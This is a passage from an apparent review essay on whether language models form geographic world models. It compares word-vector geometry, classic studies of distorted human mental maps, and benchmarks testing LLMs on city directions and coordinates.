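P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i P_j is what it would be if the words were scattered independently. M_ij is positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance and negative for pairs that avoid each other. Algorithms such as Word2Vec learn, to a good approximation, vectors whose inner products reproduce the strongest patterns in this table. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.)

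The theory's symmetry assumption is that M_ij depends only on distance in time or space, so M_ij is about the same for January and February as for June and July.

For example, suppose M is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors must reproduce those numbers as inner products. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for spring, summer, autumn and winter, do this exactly, and they lie on a circle. The algorithm arrives at the circle because it fits the counts, without any separate information that the year repeats.

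With twelve months, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. A standard result in algebra says that such a table breaks down into sine and cosine waves, so that month m gets the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first pair traces a circle once a year, the second twice, and so on. In Wikipedia text, Karkada and colleagues found that M declines roughly exponentially with distance. For an exponential decline, the size of each wave is a = √(2σ ÷ (1 + σ²k²)), where k is the wave's frequency and σ is larger when the decline is slower. Higher-frequency waves are therefore smaller, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle.

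Years run in a line rather than a cycle, so their slowest wave rises from one end of history to the other, and the next one bends the line into an open curve. Places need waves in two dimensions, which produce a curved sheet. The equations have no simple solution for points as irregularly spaced as the American states, so the researchers solved that case numerically. They assumed that co-occurrence declines with the distance between the states' centres. The slow waves they predicted across the country resemble the main components of Wikipedia word vectors and of the representations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

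They then tried to break the structure by setting every entry for a pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. The vectors still formed a circle in the right order because other words carried the same information. For example, "ski" often appears near December and "hurricane" near the late summer months. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Mathematically, the circle survives because the seasonal pattern gets stronger as more words take part in it, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary.

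The evidence is less clear for cities. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* controlled co-occurrence experimentally and found that standard word-vector models can rebuild a map only if the city names appear together. A model that stores individual instances did not need this. Karkada and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to geography, but the deletion test they describe used months. Cities may have fewer helpful words than the seasons do.

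Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other shapes in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, proving a version for any symmetry that forms a mathematical group, including the rotations of a sphere. They tested it on stars and other celestial objects. Word vectors made from four old astronomy books, totaling only 131,000 tokens, put the objects in roughly the right directions on the celestial sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 between true and recovered positions (1 would be perfect). Five of the seven large language models they examined had the same kind of structure, but sharper.

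If the model also represents places on Earth on something like a sphere, a linear probe could fit the continents it was trained on and still fail on unseen ones, where the surface curves away from the probe's linear fit. The failure would then be evidence against simple linear coordinates that work everywhere, but the model could still have a curved map.

The theory implies that word counts contain *distances*, not just a list of associations for each country, though it is often read as deflating because it derives the map from those counts. In principle, vectors that capture these distances should also order towns within a country. GloVe vectors barely do, probably because the symmetry holds only without stronger influences, and borders are a strong one. Two towns on either side of a border may be close neighbours but seldom appear in the same article. Many places in the dataset are also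 obscure, which leaves few counts to learn from. Karkada and colleagues found a smaller version of the same problem with years, where the two world wars, which fill many Wikipedia articles, put kinks in an otherwise smooth curve.

### Limits of the baseline

The static vectors show that text alone can supply most of a good probe score, but not that Llama-2 gets its score in the same way. Barenholtz explicitly declines to claim that language models lack world models. The entity vectors had two advantages over a language model. Each entity was already identified, while the model has to work out from the name which Springfield is meant, and the vectors came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. Barenholtz calls the entity vectors an existence proof and warns against treating them as a fair competitor.

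The comparison also goes no further than Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Larger and newer models may have more than coarse sorting, or may do better on unseen continents, and Barenholtz asks for the baseline to be run on them. The comparison could also overstate what the language model adds. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so it probably understates what associations can do. The separation of "static" from "other" structure is also linear, so anything the two share in a nonlinear form is credited to the language model.

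Static vectors cannot adapt to context. Karkada and colleagues give the example of "May", which is also a verb. Given the word alone, a language model represents it away from the circle formed by the months. When the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, this distortion fades over successive layers. Their theory covers static vectors but does not yet explain this correction.

The baseline's main limitation is that it cannot show what a model does with the information it has. For this reason, Barenholtz set aside the behavioural experiments when he also applied the baseline to published claims about pain and emotion in language models. A model could still use a map derived from word counts when it answers. Testing this requires questions on which the map and the word statistics disagree, and Barenholtz suggests items whose location or date differs from what one would expect from their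 names and neighbours.

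## What systematic errors reveal about human mental maps

Psychologists have long asked people questions of this kind, choosing places where different kinds of memory should lead to different mistakes. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, asked people to draw a line on a circle, with north at the top, showing the direction from one American city to another. Most people put Reno, Nevada, northeast of San Diego, California. Nevada is generally east of California, but the Californian coast slants so far southeast that San Diego is more than two degrees of longitude east of Reno.

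### Random forgetting and organised memory

The psychologist Barbara Tversky argues in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992) that the evidence contradicts the simplest theory of mental maps, the "faded picture" view that they are true maps that have faded. If memory faded at random, errors would scatter evenly around the truth. Reno is about 17 degrees west of north from San Diego, so random errors would lead some people to place it east of San Diego. Very large errors would lead nearly half to do so, but never more than half, because even people who simply guessed would choose the correct side half the time. When a clear majority choose the wrong side, something in the way they remember places or reason about them must be biasing their answers eastward.

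Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store spatial relations hierarchically. In their model, people store the direction between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different states, they infer it. They remember that Reno is in Nevada, that San Diego is in California and that Nevada is east of California, so they wrongly conclude that Reno is east of San Diego. This is a hierarchical error, in which someone judges the relation of two places by the relation of the regions that contain them.

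A memory of this kind needs much less storage than a list of all 499,500 pairs among a thousand cities. If the cities are spread evenly over 50 states, 20 to a state, it needs 190 entries for the pairs of cities within each state and 1,225 for the pairs of states, or 10,725 in total. However, inferences fail where regions have awkward shapes. Even Las Vegas, near Nevada's southeastern corner, is west of the Californian town of Needles, although Nevada as a whole is east of California.

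Hirtle and Jonides (1985), in *Evidence of Hierarchies in Cognitive Maps*, mention another of Stevens and Coupe's results. People typically put Seattle southwest of Montreal, presumably because the United States is south of Canada, but Seattle is actually northwest. Most people also think that Portland, Maine, is north of Portland, Oregon, though it is well south. Stevens and Coupe's model can explain this too, since Maine borders Canada and Oregon does not. But people might make the same mistake because they remember the Canadian border as straighter than it is, and a single error is rarely enough to show which explanation is right.

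Stevens and Coupe also had people learn invented maps in the laboratory and found the same kind of error. Nobody could have picked up a false belief about an invented city from a teacher or a book, so the learners must have produced the errors themselves.

### Alignment and rotation

Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, looked for errors that come from the way people see shapes. She starts from the observation that continents on a map are irregular shapes on a background, and that the exact position of such a shape is harder to remember than its position relative to something else. People may relate the shape to a neighbouring one and remember the two as more lined up than they are (an alignment error). Or they may relate it to the frame of the map, whose sides run north-south and east-west, and remember a tilted shape as more upright than it is (a rotation error).

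World maps show the United States beside Europe, which is farther north, and North America above South America, most of which is farther east. If people line these continents up, they should place European cities too far south and South American cities too far west. To test this, Tversky chose pairs of cities with similar latitudes or longitudes, for which alignment would reverse the true order. She also included pairs whose directions were clearly diagonal, to hide the purpose of the test. Stanford students drew the direction from one city to the other on a circle, as in Stevens and Coupe's task.

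To study rotation, Tversky used the area around the university. San Francisco Bay runs from northwest to southeast, but many residents think of it as running north to south, which should lead them to misjudge which of two local cities is farther west.

| Pair | True relation | Predicted error | Due north-south or east-west | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia–Rome | Rome is farther north | 78% | 12% | 10% |
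| Los Angeles–Algiers | Algiers is farther north | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Chicago–Monaco | Monaco is farther north | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Washington–Madrid | Madrid is farther north | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| Seattle–Paris | Paris is farther north | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| New York–Santiago | New York is farther west | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Miami–Lima | Miami is farther west | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Boston–Rio de Janeiro | Boston is farther west | 59% | 5% | 36% |
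| Palo Alto–Monterey | Palo Alto is farther west | 62% | 11% | 28% |
| Redwood City–Santa Cruz | Redwood City is farther west | 71% | 10% | 20% |
| Oakland–San Jose | Oakland is farther west | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Berkeley–Palo Alto | Berkeley is farther west | 72% | 5% | 23% |

For every pair, significantly more students made the predicted error than chose the correct side. Tversky did not count lines drawn exactly along a compass direction as support, since people may draw those when they are unsure. Most students put Rio west of Boston, although it is far to the east, by about 28 degrees of longitude.

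Drawing an arrow is an unusual task, so Tversky also showed students two maps and asked which looked more correct. One was accurate, and the other had the continents more closely aligned. For the Americas, 65% of 115 students chose the false map, and 63% of 215 chose a false world map with the Americas moved into line with Europe and Africa. In another test, 60 students placed a cut-out of South America in a frame marked with the compass directions, and 75% set it too upright.

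People made these errors even about places they knew well. Tversky asked students to sketch the roads around the campus, including one that crosses the main thoroughfare at 60 degrees and leads to the university's main entrance. All 45 students whose sketches were usable drew that crossing as a right angle.

The experiment that best isolates a perceptual cause used meaningless shapes instead of geography. Students looked at four shapes or pairs of shapes in frames, for 15 seconds each, and then tried to stick cut-outs of them in the same positions in empty frames. Each student got a score between −4 and +4, with one point off for every item that came out more aligned or more upright than the original. The averages were −1.96 for shapes with internal detail and −2.05 for plain ones. Another group was told beforehand that people tend to line shapes up with the frame or with each other, and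 that they should avoid this. They averaged −1.97, so the warning made practically no difference. Students who could look at the originals while they worked averaged only −0.62, so most of the error arose in memory.

### Response times and distances

Response times can show how people organise places even when their answers are correct. Tversky's 1992 review describes an experiment by R. N. Wilton in which British participants judged statements such as "Edinburgh is north of Sussex" and "London is north of Liverpool". They answered faster when the places were in different countries, such as Scotland and England, even if those places were closer together than a pair in the same country.

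R. H. Maki found a similar pattern with cities in the neighbouring states of North Dakota and Minnesota. When both cities were in the same state, people took longer to say which was farther east or west if the cities were close together, as we would expect if they were comparing positions on a mental picture. When the cities were in different states, people answered quickly whatever the distance, apparently because they could answer from the states alone.

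In an experiment by Albert Stevens, people who had just compared Ohio with California were faster to compare Cleveland with San Francisco, cities in those states. They were not faster to compare Indianapolis with Reno, although the path across the map is much the same. Hirtle and Jonides point out that if people scanned across a mental picture, they should have been faster for both pairs.

States have official borders, and people could have learned facts about them separately from any map. Hirtle and Jonides therefore looked for groups that exist only in a person's mind. They recruited six women who had spent at least two and a half years at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Each memorised a list of 32 local landmarks and recited it 14 times, usually starting from a landmark the experimenters named. If she always recited certain landmarks together, in whatever order, the researchers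 counted them as a group. Several women grouped the river, the train station, a bridge and the farmers' market, but each had her own set of groups.

Hirtle and Jonides then chose pairs of landmarks about the same distance apart, one pair within a group and the other across two groups. The women tended to judge the distance across groups as longer. The same bias appeared when they typed numerical estimates, arranged wooden blocks as a map and drew sketches, but the effect was small. The numerical estimates correlated with the true distances at 0.80. A statistical model that predicted the estimates from true distance, the person and group membership had an R² of 0.67, and group membership contributed only 0.01 of that. For the block maps, it contributed 0.03.

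Reciting the list may have created the groups. Five of the women returned six weeks later, when all of them had forgotten part of the list. For four of them, the new groups resembled their own earlier groups more than anyone else's. This makes it less likely that the groups were an accident of recitation, though Hirtle and Jonides concede that the women might have reused their old recitation strategy. McNamara, Hardy and Hirtle (1989) later used the same method with layouts that people learned in the laboratory. These layouts had no visible boundaries, but distance estimates again depended on whether two objects belonged to the same group in a person's recall.

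When Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin asked students at Arizona State University about distances on their campus, the students judged an ordinary building to be closer to a well-known landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map can reproduce both answers, because the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions. Tversky suspects that people would make the two estimates match if asked for both at once, since they know that distances are symmetric.

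Random error can also make two estimates of one distance differ, so asymmetry alone is not evidence of this effect. In a study by Cadwallader, only 259 of 1,500 estimates were symmetric, but Hirtle and Jonides note that there was no baseline to separate a consistent bias from noise. The landmark effect is more informative because it has a predictable direction. In *Symmetry and Asymmetry of Human Spatial Memory*, McNamara and Diwadkar (1997) found that estimates were often asymmetric between landmarks and neighbouring non-landmarks, but typically symmetric for other pairs.

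### Distorted maps or biased reasoning

Random fading alone can't explain these errors, but it is unclear where the distortion occurs. People might store South America in the wrong place and report its position faithfully, or they might store scattered facts that are mostly true and make a mistake when they combine them. Tversky accepts in her 1992 review that either or both could produce the errors, and that behaviour seldom shows which. Hirtle and Jonides face the same ambiguity in Ann Arbor. The women might have misplaced the landmarks in memory, or the effort of thinking across two groups might have made the distance seem longer.

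In *Reasoning About Geography*, Friedman and Brown (2000) argue that most geographical errors come from reasoning. They asked 60 students at the University of Alberta to estimate the latitudes of 68 cities in North America, Europe and northern Africa. If the students had mentally slid Europe south to line it up with the United States, their estimates for all European cities should have been too far south by similar amounts. Instead, they placed northern European cities fairly well and Mediterranean cities much too far south, with a sharp break between the two groups. They put Nice with Paris in the northern group and Milan in the southern one, although Milan is north of Nice. The students apparently thought of France as a northern country and Italy as a southern one.

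Friedman and Brown call the underlying process plausible reasoning. Someone who does not know the latitude of Athens may still know that Greece is warm, that warm countries tend to be near the equator and that Europe is north of it. An estimate of 15 degrees north then seems reasonable, but the true figure is 38. A person can therefore make a large, systematic error about location using only roughly true associations with regions and climate, without any positions on a map. This weakens any inference from systematic errors to a map, in students or in language models.

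The theory also predicts that people who know very little about a region will place all its cities near one typical value. Canadian students ordered North American cities well from west to east, with rank correlations between about 0.76 and 0.86, but for South American cities the correlations were between 0.09 and 0.25. They gave nearly all South American cities a longitude of about 100 degrees west, which is off the Pacific coast of the continent. They knew which continent a city was in but almost nothing about its position there, so their estimates resembled those of an oracle given only region labels.

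### Changing one belief to see which others move

Friedman and Brown used a method called seeding to find out how such beliefs depend on one another. They asked people for a set of estimates, told them the true positions of a few cities, and then asked for all the estimates again. Changes in the estimates for other places show how people connect the new facts to their other beliefs.

In one experiment, 60 students estimated the latitudes of 22 European and 22 African cities. Half of them then learned that Athens is at 38 degrees north and Lisbon at 39. The other half learned that Tunis and Algiers are both at 37. The numbers are almost the same, so a simple tendency to move estimates towards a number one has just heard should affect both groups alike. These are the average estimates, with negative numbers for latitudes south of the equator:

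| | Northern Europe | Southern Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 53.0 | 41.8 | 2.1 |
| Before learning about Athens and Lisbon | 43.4 | 15.1 | −20.4 |
| After | 50.1 | 30.7 | −15.6 |
| Before learning about Tunis and Algiers | 46.2 | 13.7 | −18.4 |
| After | 52.6 | 29.8 | −5.9 |

The students first placed southern Europe at roughly the latitude of Senegal. Facts about Athens and Lisbon moved their estimates for southern Europe north by about 16 degrees, and so did facts about Tunis and Algiers. Their estimates for Africa moved by 4.8 degrees after the facts about Athens and Lisbon and by 12.6 degrees after those about Tunis and Algiers.

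Friedman and Brown attribute the difference to the students' belief that Europe is north of Africa. Moving Athens to 38 degrees is consistent with this belief, so Africa can stay where it is. But if Tunis is at 37 degrees, part of Africa is well north of where the students had put Italy and Spain. To keep Europe north of Africa, they have to move southern Europe north as well.

The African estimates did not become more accurate, even though their average moved towards the truth. In the group that learned about Tunis and Algiers, the mean size of the errors was 24.2 degrees before and 23.9 after. The students moved their estimates for the whole region north without knowing which of its cities belonged where, so some estimates got closer to the true latitudes and others got farther away.

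With longitudes, a true fact could even make other answers worse. Friedman and Brown told 120 students that longitude runs from 0 degrees at Greenwich to 180 at the date line. They told half the students that the date line passes through Fiji and the other half that it passes through the western Aleutians, an Alaskan island chain. The average estimate for North American cities was 94 degrees west in the Fiji group and 121 in the Aleutians group, while the average for South America was about 100 in both. The Fiji group therefore placed South America directly south of North America, and the Aleutians group placed it south of North America's eastern part.

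The students then learned the longitude of one South American city, either Lima or Rio. They correctly moved South America east, but most also moved North America east, which kept the two continents in roughly the same relative position. Among those who had heard about Fiji and Rio, the mean error for North American cities rose from 28 to 40 degrees. The students had preserved a false belief about how the continents line up and made fairly good estimates worse.

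### What the dispute settles

Friedman and Brown's results are strong evidence against the idea that people remember each continent as a fixed, slightly misplaced outline, because a passing remark about Fiji should not move such an outline by 27 degrees. They also point out that four of Tversky's five pairs between the Americas and the Old World compared a northern American city with a Mediterranean one, and regional beliefs would produce the same errors for those pairs. When they repeated the compass task with pairs from two northern regions or two southern ones, the illusion disappeared.

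Their account does not easily explain some of Tversky's other results. Seattle and Paris are both northern cities, yet 54% of the Stanford students put Paris too far south and only 20% put it on the correct side. Perhaps Seattle seems especially far north because it is close to Canada. The meaningless shapes are harder to explain, because people still straightened them even though they have no climate, country or familiar neighbours to reason about. Perception or visual memory must cause some errors of this kind, even if reasoning about regions causes many of the errors about real cities. Friedman and Brown allow for this, and say explicitly that they do not deny that mental maps exist.

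Other experiments suggest that part of the distortion arises when people answer. Tversky had 24 students study invented maps with four cities each. On a scale from −4 to +4, where negative scores mean alignment or rotation errors, they averaged −1.46 when they judged the direction between two cities and −1.08 when they sketched the whole map. A sketch has to fit all four cities together, which seems to have corrected some mistakes. If the students had read both answers off one distorted image, the two scores should have been the same.

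Plumert and Hund (2001) had children and adults learn the locations of objects in a space divided into regions by boundaries, then try to put the objects back. They placed objects from different regions too far apart but did not pull them towards the centre of each region, although a theory by Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan had predicted that they would. When the experimenters removed the boundaries before the test, adults and 11-year-olds who had learned with the most prominent boundaries did pull objects towards the centres. Apparently they relied more on the region when they were less sure of the exact place.

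A simple formula shows how this could happen without any distorted memory:

estimate = w × remembered position + (1 − w) × centre of the region

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to the memory of the item. Suppose someone remembers an object as 10 centimetres from the left edge of a region whose centre is 30 centimetres from that edge. The estimate is 12 centimetres if w = 0.9 and 20 centimetres if w = 0.5, so the error is five times as large with the lower weight, even though the stored position is the same. Combining the two sources can be sensible, since the centre of the region is a reasonable guess when the memory of the item is vague.

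### Inconsistent but useful

If people assemble answers from several sources, the answers may not fit together. Suppose three streets form a triangle and someone remembers each pair as meeting at a right angle. The angles would add up to 270 degrees, but the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180. Each judgment is close enough to be useful, but nobody could draw all three on one sheet of paper. Tversky concluded in 1981 that mental maps "may be impossible figures", and repeated the point in 1992. Holyoak and Mah found that people's distance estimates change with the viewpoint they imagine, which is another reason to doubt that all the answers come from a single map.

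Yet people find their way around, and much of what they report is right. The women in Ann Arbor estimated distances well despite a consistent bias. The Alberta students misplaced the Mediterranean by many degrees, but their north-to-south ordering of cities had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true order. Tversky found the errors by choosing pairs for which the usual shortcuts fail, so the percentages in those experiments are weak evidence of how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

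If a language model misjudged Reno's location, or gave distances that no single map could satisfy, that alone would not show that it lacked a usable world model, unless we were willing to say the same of people, who make similar errors. But we can't excuse every inconsistency, because a theory compatible with all of them could not be tested. The human evidence is persuasive because researchers predicted the direction of the errors from a proposed structure, and could then change people's answers by changing a boundary or supplying a fact.

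The usefulness of a distorted map also depends on the task. When the Stanford students sketched the roads around their campus, 31 of the 45 put north towards the left of the page, and a typical sketch had the university at the bottom centre, where the student was sitting. They straightened the roads to run parallel to the edges of the paper. Such a sketch gives the wrong angle for the road to the main entrance, but someone who followed it would turn left and right at the correct places and reach the university.

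## Testing language models for human distortions of place

The questions that exposed these errors in people need only words, so researchers can put them to a language model almost unchanged. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) ran the first direct test in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 questions such as "What is the intercardinal direction from San Diego, California to Reno, Nevada?" and told the models to give only the direction. The intercardinal directions are northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. They asked every model each of the same 14 questions ten times, always in a new conversation.

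In seven of the pairs, the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. San Diego–Reno and Portland–Toronto come from Stevens and Coupe, and Rome–Philadelphia and Monaco–Chicago come from Tversky's work on alignment errors, which Fulman and colleagues count as a kind of hierarchical error. The other seven pairs were controls. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten. The angle is how far the line between the cities is from running exactly north-south or east-west.

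| Pair | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Angle | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region suggests the wrong answer** | | | | | | |
| Wilmington–Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 35° | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego–Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 17° | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis–Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 12° | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana–San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 11° | 3 | 1 | 0 |
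| Portland–Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 4° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco–Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome–Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Controls** | | | | | | |
| Santo Domingo–Miami | Northwest | – | 38° | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Minneapolis–Chicago | Southeast | – | 37° | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | Southwest | – | 23° | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Havana–Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 20° | 0 | 10 | 8 |
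| San Antonio–Houston | Northeast | Southeast | 9° | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| New York–Quito | Southwest | Southeast | 6° | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lisbon–New York | Northwest | – | 2° | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the region suggested the wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama-2 7%. On the controls, all three scored between 86% and 89%. Over all 14 questions, the item scores come to 59%, 51% and 48%. (The paper's own totals are 55%, 47% and 45%, apparently because it divides by 150 answers instead of 140.)

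The mistakes also had a pattern. Toronto is almost due east of Portland and slightly south, and the models nearly always got the "east" right and the "south" wrong. In six of the seven misleading pairs, the most common wrong answer kept the main direction and reversed only the smaller component. In all seven, the most common wrong answer matched the relative positions of the larger regions.

GPT-4 could also state the coordinates of the cities when asked. It gave the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto, which put Portland almost two degrees farther north, but it still gave the wrong direction. Fulman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models answer from associations in text rather than by calculating. This is only one case, but in it GPT-4 fails Marcus's requirement that different answers about a thing should draw on a single record, because its answer about direction did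 not depend on the coordinates it could state.

### Misleading regions or hard questions?

The misleading pairs were also harder because they lie closer to a compass axis, at 12 degrees on average compared with 19 for the controls. Toronto, for example, is about 3,400 kilometres from Portland but only about 210 kilometres farther south. A model that places each city to within a few hundred kilometres would often get such a pair wrong, even if its errors were random. Fulman and colleagues report that accuracy tended to fall as the angle shrank, so comparing the misleading pairs with the controls doesn't separate the effect of angle from that of regional bias.

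Among pairs in the table within 12 degrees of an axis, the models were right on 9% of answers for the five misleading pairs and 82% for the three controls. This is a rough check, but the angle alone can't explain a difference that large. However, three controls are very few, and Lisbon–New York is a poor one because its correct answer, northwest, is also the most common wrong answer for Rome and Monaco. A model that answered "northwest" for every trip from Europe to the United States would get Lisbon right and Rome and Monaco wrong.

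It would also have a point. The shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia sets out towards the northwest, because shortest routes on a globe curve towards the pole. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, a later benchmark of geographical reasoning, use the standard formula for this initial direction:

θ = atan2(sin Δλ · cos φ₂, cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the start and the destination, Δλ is the difference in longitude, and θ is measured clockwise from north. The formula gives 301 degrees for Rome–Philadelphia and 305 for Monaco–Chicago, both northwest. For Portland–Toronto it gives 78 degrees, slightly north of east. The models probably did not calculate these bearings, but the usual "wrong" answer to three of the seven misleading questions is correct on one ordinary reading of "direction". Excluding those three questions raises GPT-4's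 score on misleading pairs from 33% to 58%, GPT-3.5's to 28% and Llama-2's to 13%.

Conversely, Fulman and colleagues classed the Quito question as a control, even though Quito is west of New York while South America lies mostly southeast of the United States. GPT-4 was wrong all ten times and most often answered "southeast", as someone reasoning from the positions of the continents would. This may be another hierarchical error, but moving the question to the other group after seeing the answers would bias the comparison.

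The 420 answers also provide much less evidence than 420 independent answers would. Stevens and Coupe questioned many people, each with a separate memory, but ten runs of one model all use the same memory, so a single misplaced city can produce ten wrong answers. Counting each question once is safer. GPT-4 was mostly wrong on five of the seven misleading pairs, and tossing a coin to choose between the two sides would do at least that badly 23% of the time. The case for a bias is stronger for Llama-2, which was mostly right on none of the seven.

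Finally, a model may answer the best-known items correctly because its training data explained the illusion. Articles and textbooks on mental maps, for example, explain that Reno is west of San Diego. The scores show no clear sign of this, since GPT-3.5 got Reno right eight times and the stronger GPT-4 only twice. But newer models have had more chances to be trained on the answers, and the test itself can now be in their training data too.

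*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) reports possible contamination of this kind in its own benchmark, which has 5,760 questions about imaginary walks along lakes, islands and roads. GPT-4.5 got every question right on five of the six templates and every question wrong on the sixth. Cohn and Blackwell had no good explanation for this and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark.

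### What a matched control would look like

A better test would compare questions that differ only in whether the region misleads. Suppose we ask which is farther north, Portland in Oregon or one of three eastern cities:

- Toronto is 1.9 degrees south of Portland, but Canada suggests that it is north.
- Rochester, New York, across Lake Ontario from Toronto, is 2.4 degrees south of Portland, and no national border is involved.
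- Quebec City is 1.3 degrees north of Portland, as Canada suggests.

If a model relies on which country each city is in, it should get Rochester and Quebec City right and Toronto wrong. Toronto should be about as hard as the other two if the model's memory is merely imprecise.

Three cities prove little, but a computer could generate hundreds of such pairs from a list of places along many borders. For each north-south separation d, the regional effect would be

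effect(d) = accuracy when the region suggests the right answer − accuracy when it suggests the wrong one

Random position errors would lower both accuracies as d shrinks, but the difference between them would stay near zero. Most of the pairs would never have appeared in a psychology article. The researchers would have to label the pairs before seeing any answers.

The question's wording also matters. Asking which city is farther north removes the ambiguity about shortest routes and avoids intercardinal directions, such as northeast. Cohn and Blackwell found that nearly all models did worse on these than on north, south, east and west, even when the questions involved no real places.

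Each question should also appear in both orders. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked whether one Californian postal code was west of another, sometimes argued that the codes increase from west to east. When the codes were swapped, it sometimes argued that they increase from east to west.

Even trivial rewording can change a model's answer. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, given the prompt "Name a country, please" 200 times, named Japan 168 times. With "Please name a country", it named Canada 104 times. Testing a model with only one wording of the Reno question could therefore easily give a misleading score.

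The closest thing to a matched control so far is in a smaller companion study, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024). It tested four models, including Gemini 1.0 Pro, on ten direction questions, and then tested GPT-4 on twelve more questions about other distortions. One was whether Pittsburgh or New Haven is closer to Philadelphia. New Haven is about 200 kilometres closer, but GPT-4 chose Pittsburgh, which is in the same state as Philadelphia, all ten times. Between Pittsburgh and Johnstown, both in Pennsylvania, it correctly chose Johnstown all ten times, although the difference is only about 60 kilometres.

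A second set of cities gave the same result. GPT-4 always rated Houston as closer to Dallas than Oklahoma City is, though Houston is about 55 kilometres farther away. It always correctly rated Austin as closer to Dallas than Houston is, a difference of about 70 kilometres. Imprecise memory does not explain these errors well, because GPT-4 was right on comparisons about as fine or finer when no state line was involved. People make the same mistake when they overestimate distances between places in different groups. This is better evidence than the direction questions, though it rests on two sets of cities and one model.

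The questions about rotation errors were less well matched to their controls. Asked whether Wilmington or Jacksonville in North Carolina is farther west, GPT-4 was right only two times out of ten. It was right every time on the control, which compared Wilmington with Morehead City. But Morehead City is more than twice as far east of Wilmington as Jacksonville is, so the control was easier. On another control, which compared Los Angeles with San Francisco, GPT-4 was right only half the time. Fulman and colleagues say the companion study is not a statistically valid assessment, and they planned a follow-up with hundreds of cities.

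### Coordinates, names and levels of detail

*GPSBench* is much larger, with 17 tasks and 57,800 questions built from a database of cities with more than 15,000 people. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models: five from OpenAI (including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and two from Mistral. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

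The best models calculate well when the prompt includes coordinates. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both the distance and the initial direction between two points. When given only the names of two cities on the same continent, GPT-5.1 chose the correct direction from four compass options 58.5% of the time. The average for all 14 models was 51.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that models can do the geometry but can't supply accurate positions from memory.

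However, the models also did poorly on the same four-way question when the prompt gave coordinates, averaging 53.6%. GPT-4.1 scored only 47.5% on choosing a compass direction from coordinates, which is strange because it scored 97.5% on calculating the initial direction. Errors in the answer key may partly explain this. In one sample question, the listed answer for the direction from 0.06° north, 34.29° east to 40.25° north, 8.39° west is west, but the paper's own formula gives 321 degrees, which is closer to north. A model that calculated correctly would be marked wrong, so the comparison between names and coordinates is less informative than it looks.

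A reverse task gave the models coordinates and asked which city is there. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, scored 59.4%, 26.4% and 1.0%. Accuracy fell from country to province to city, as we would expect if models store a country for each place and little else. This pattern resembles the strong separation between countries that Barenholtz found in activations.

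But the task gives no credit for naming a larger city near a small town. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of the neighbouring state, and scored zero, as it would have for answering Lima. Someone with a good map that showed only large cities would also score zero on small towns. Measuring the error in kilometres would distinguish a coarse map from a list of countries much better than counting exact names.

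Truong and colleagues also moved the coordinates by random amounts, typically between 10 metres and a kilometre. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 82% for countries and between 6% and 9% for cities. They took this stability as a sign of understanding rather than memorisation. It does suggest that the models had not memorised exact strings of digits, but a kilometre is less than a hundredth of a degree of latitude, so a lookup table with coordinates rounded to one decimal place would usually pass the same test. Testing how finely a model distinguishes places would require moving the points by tens or hundreds of kilometres and checking whether the answers change when the points cross a border.

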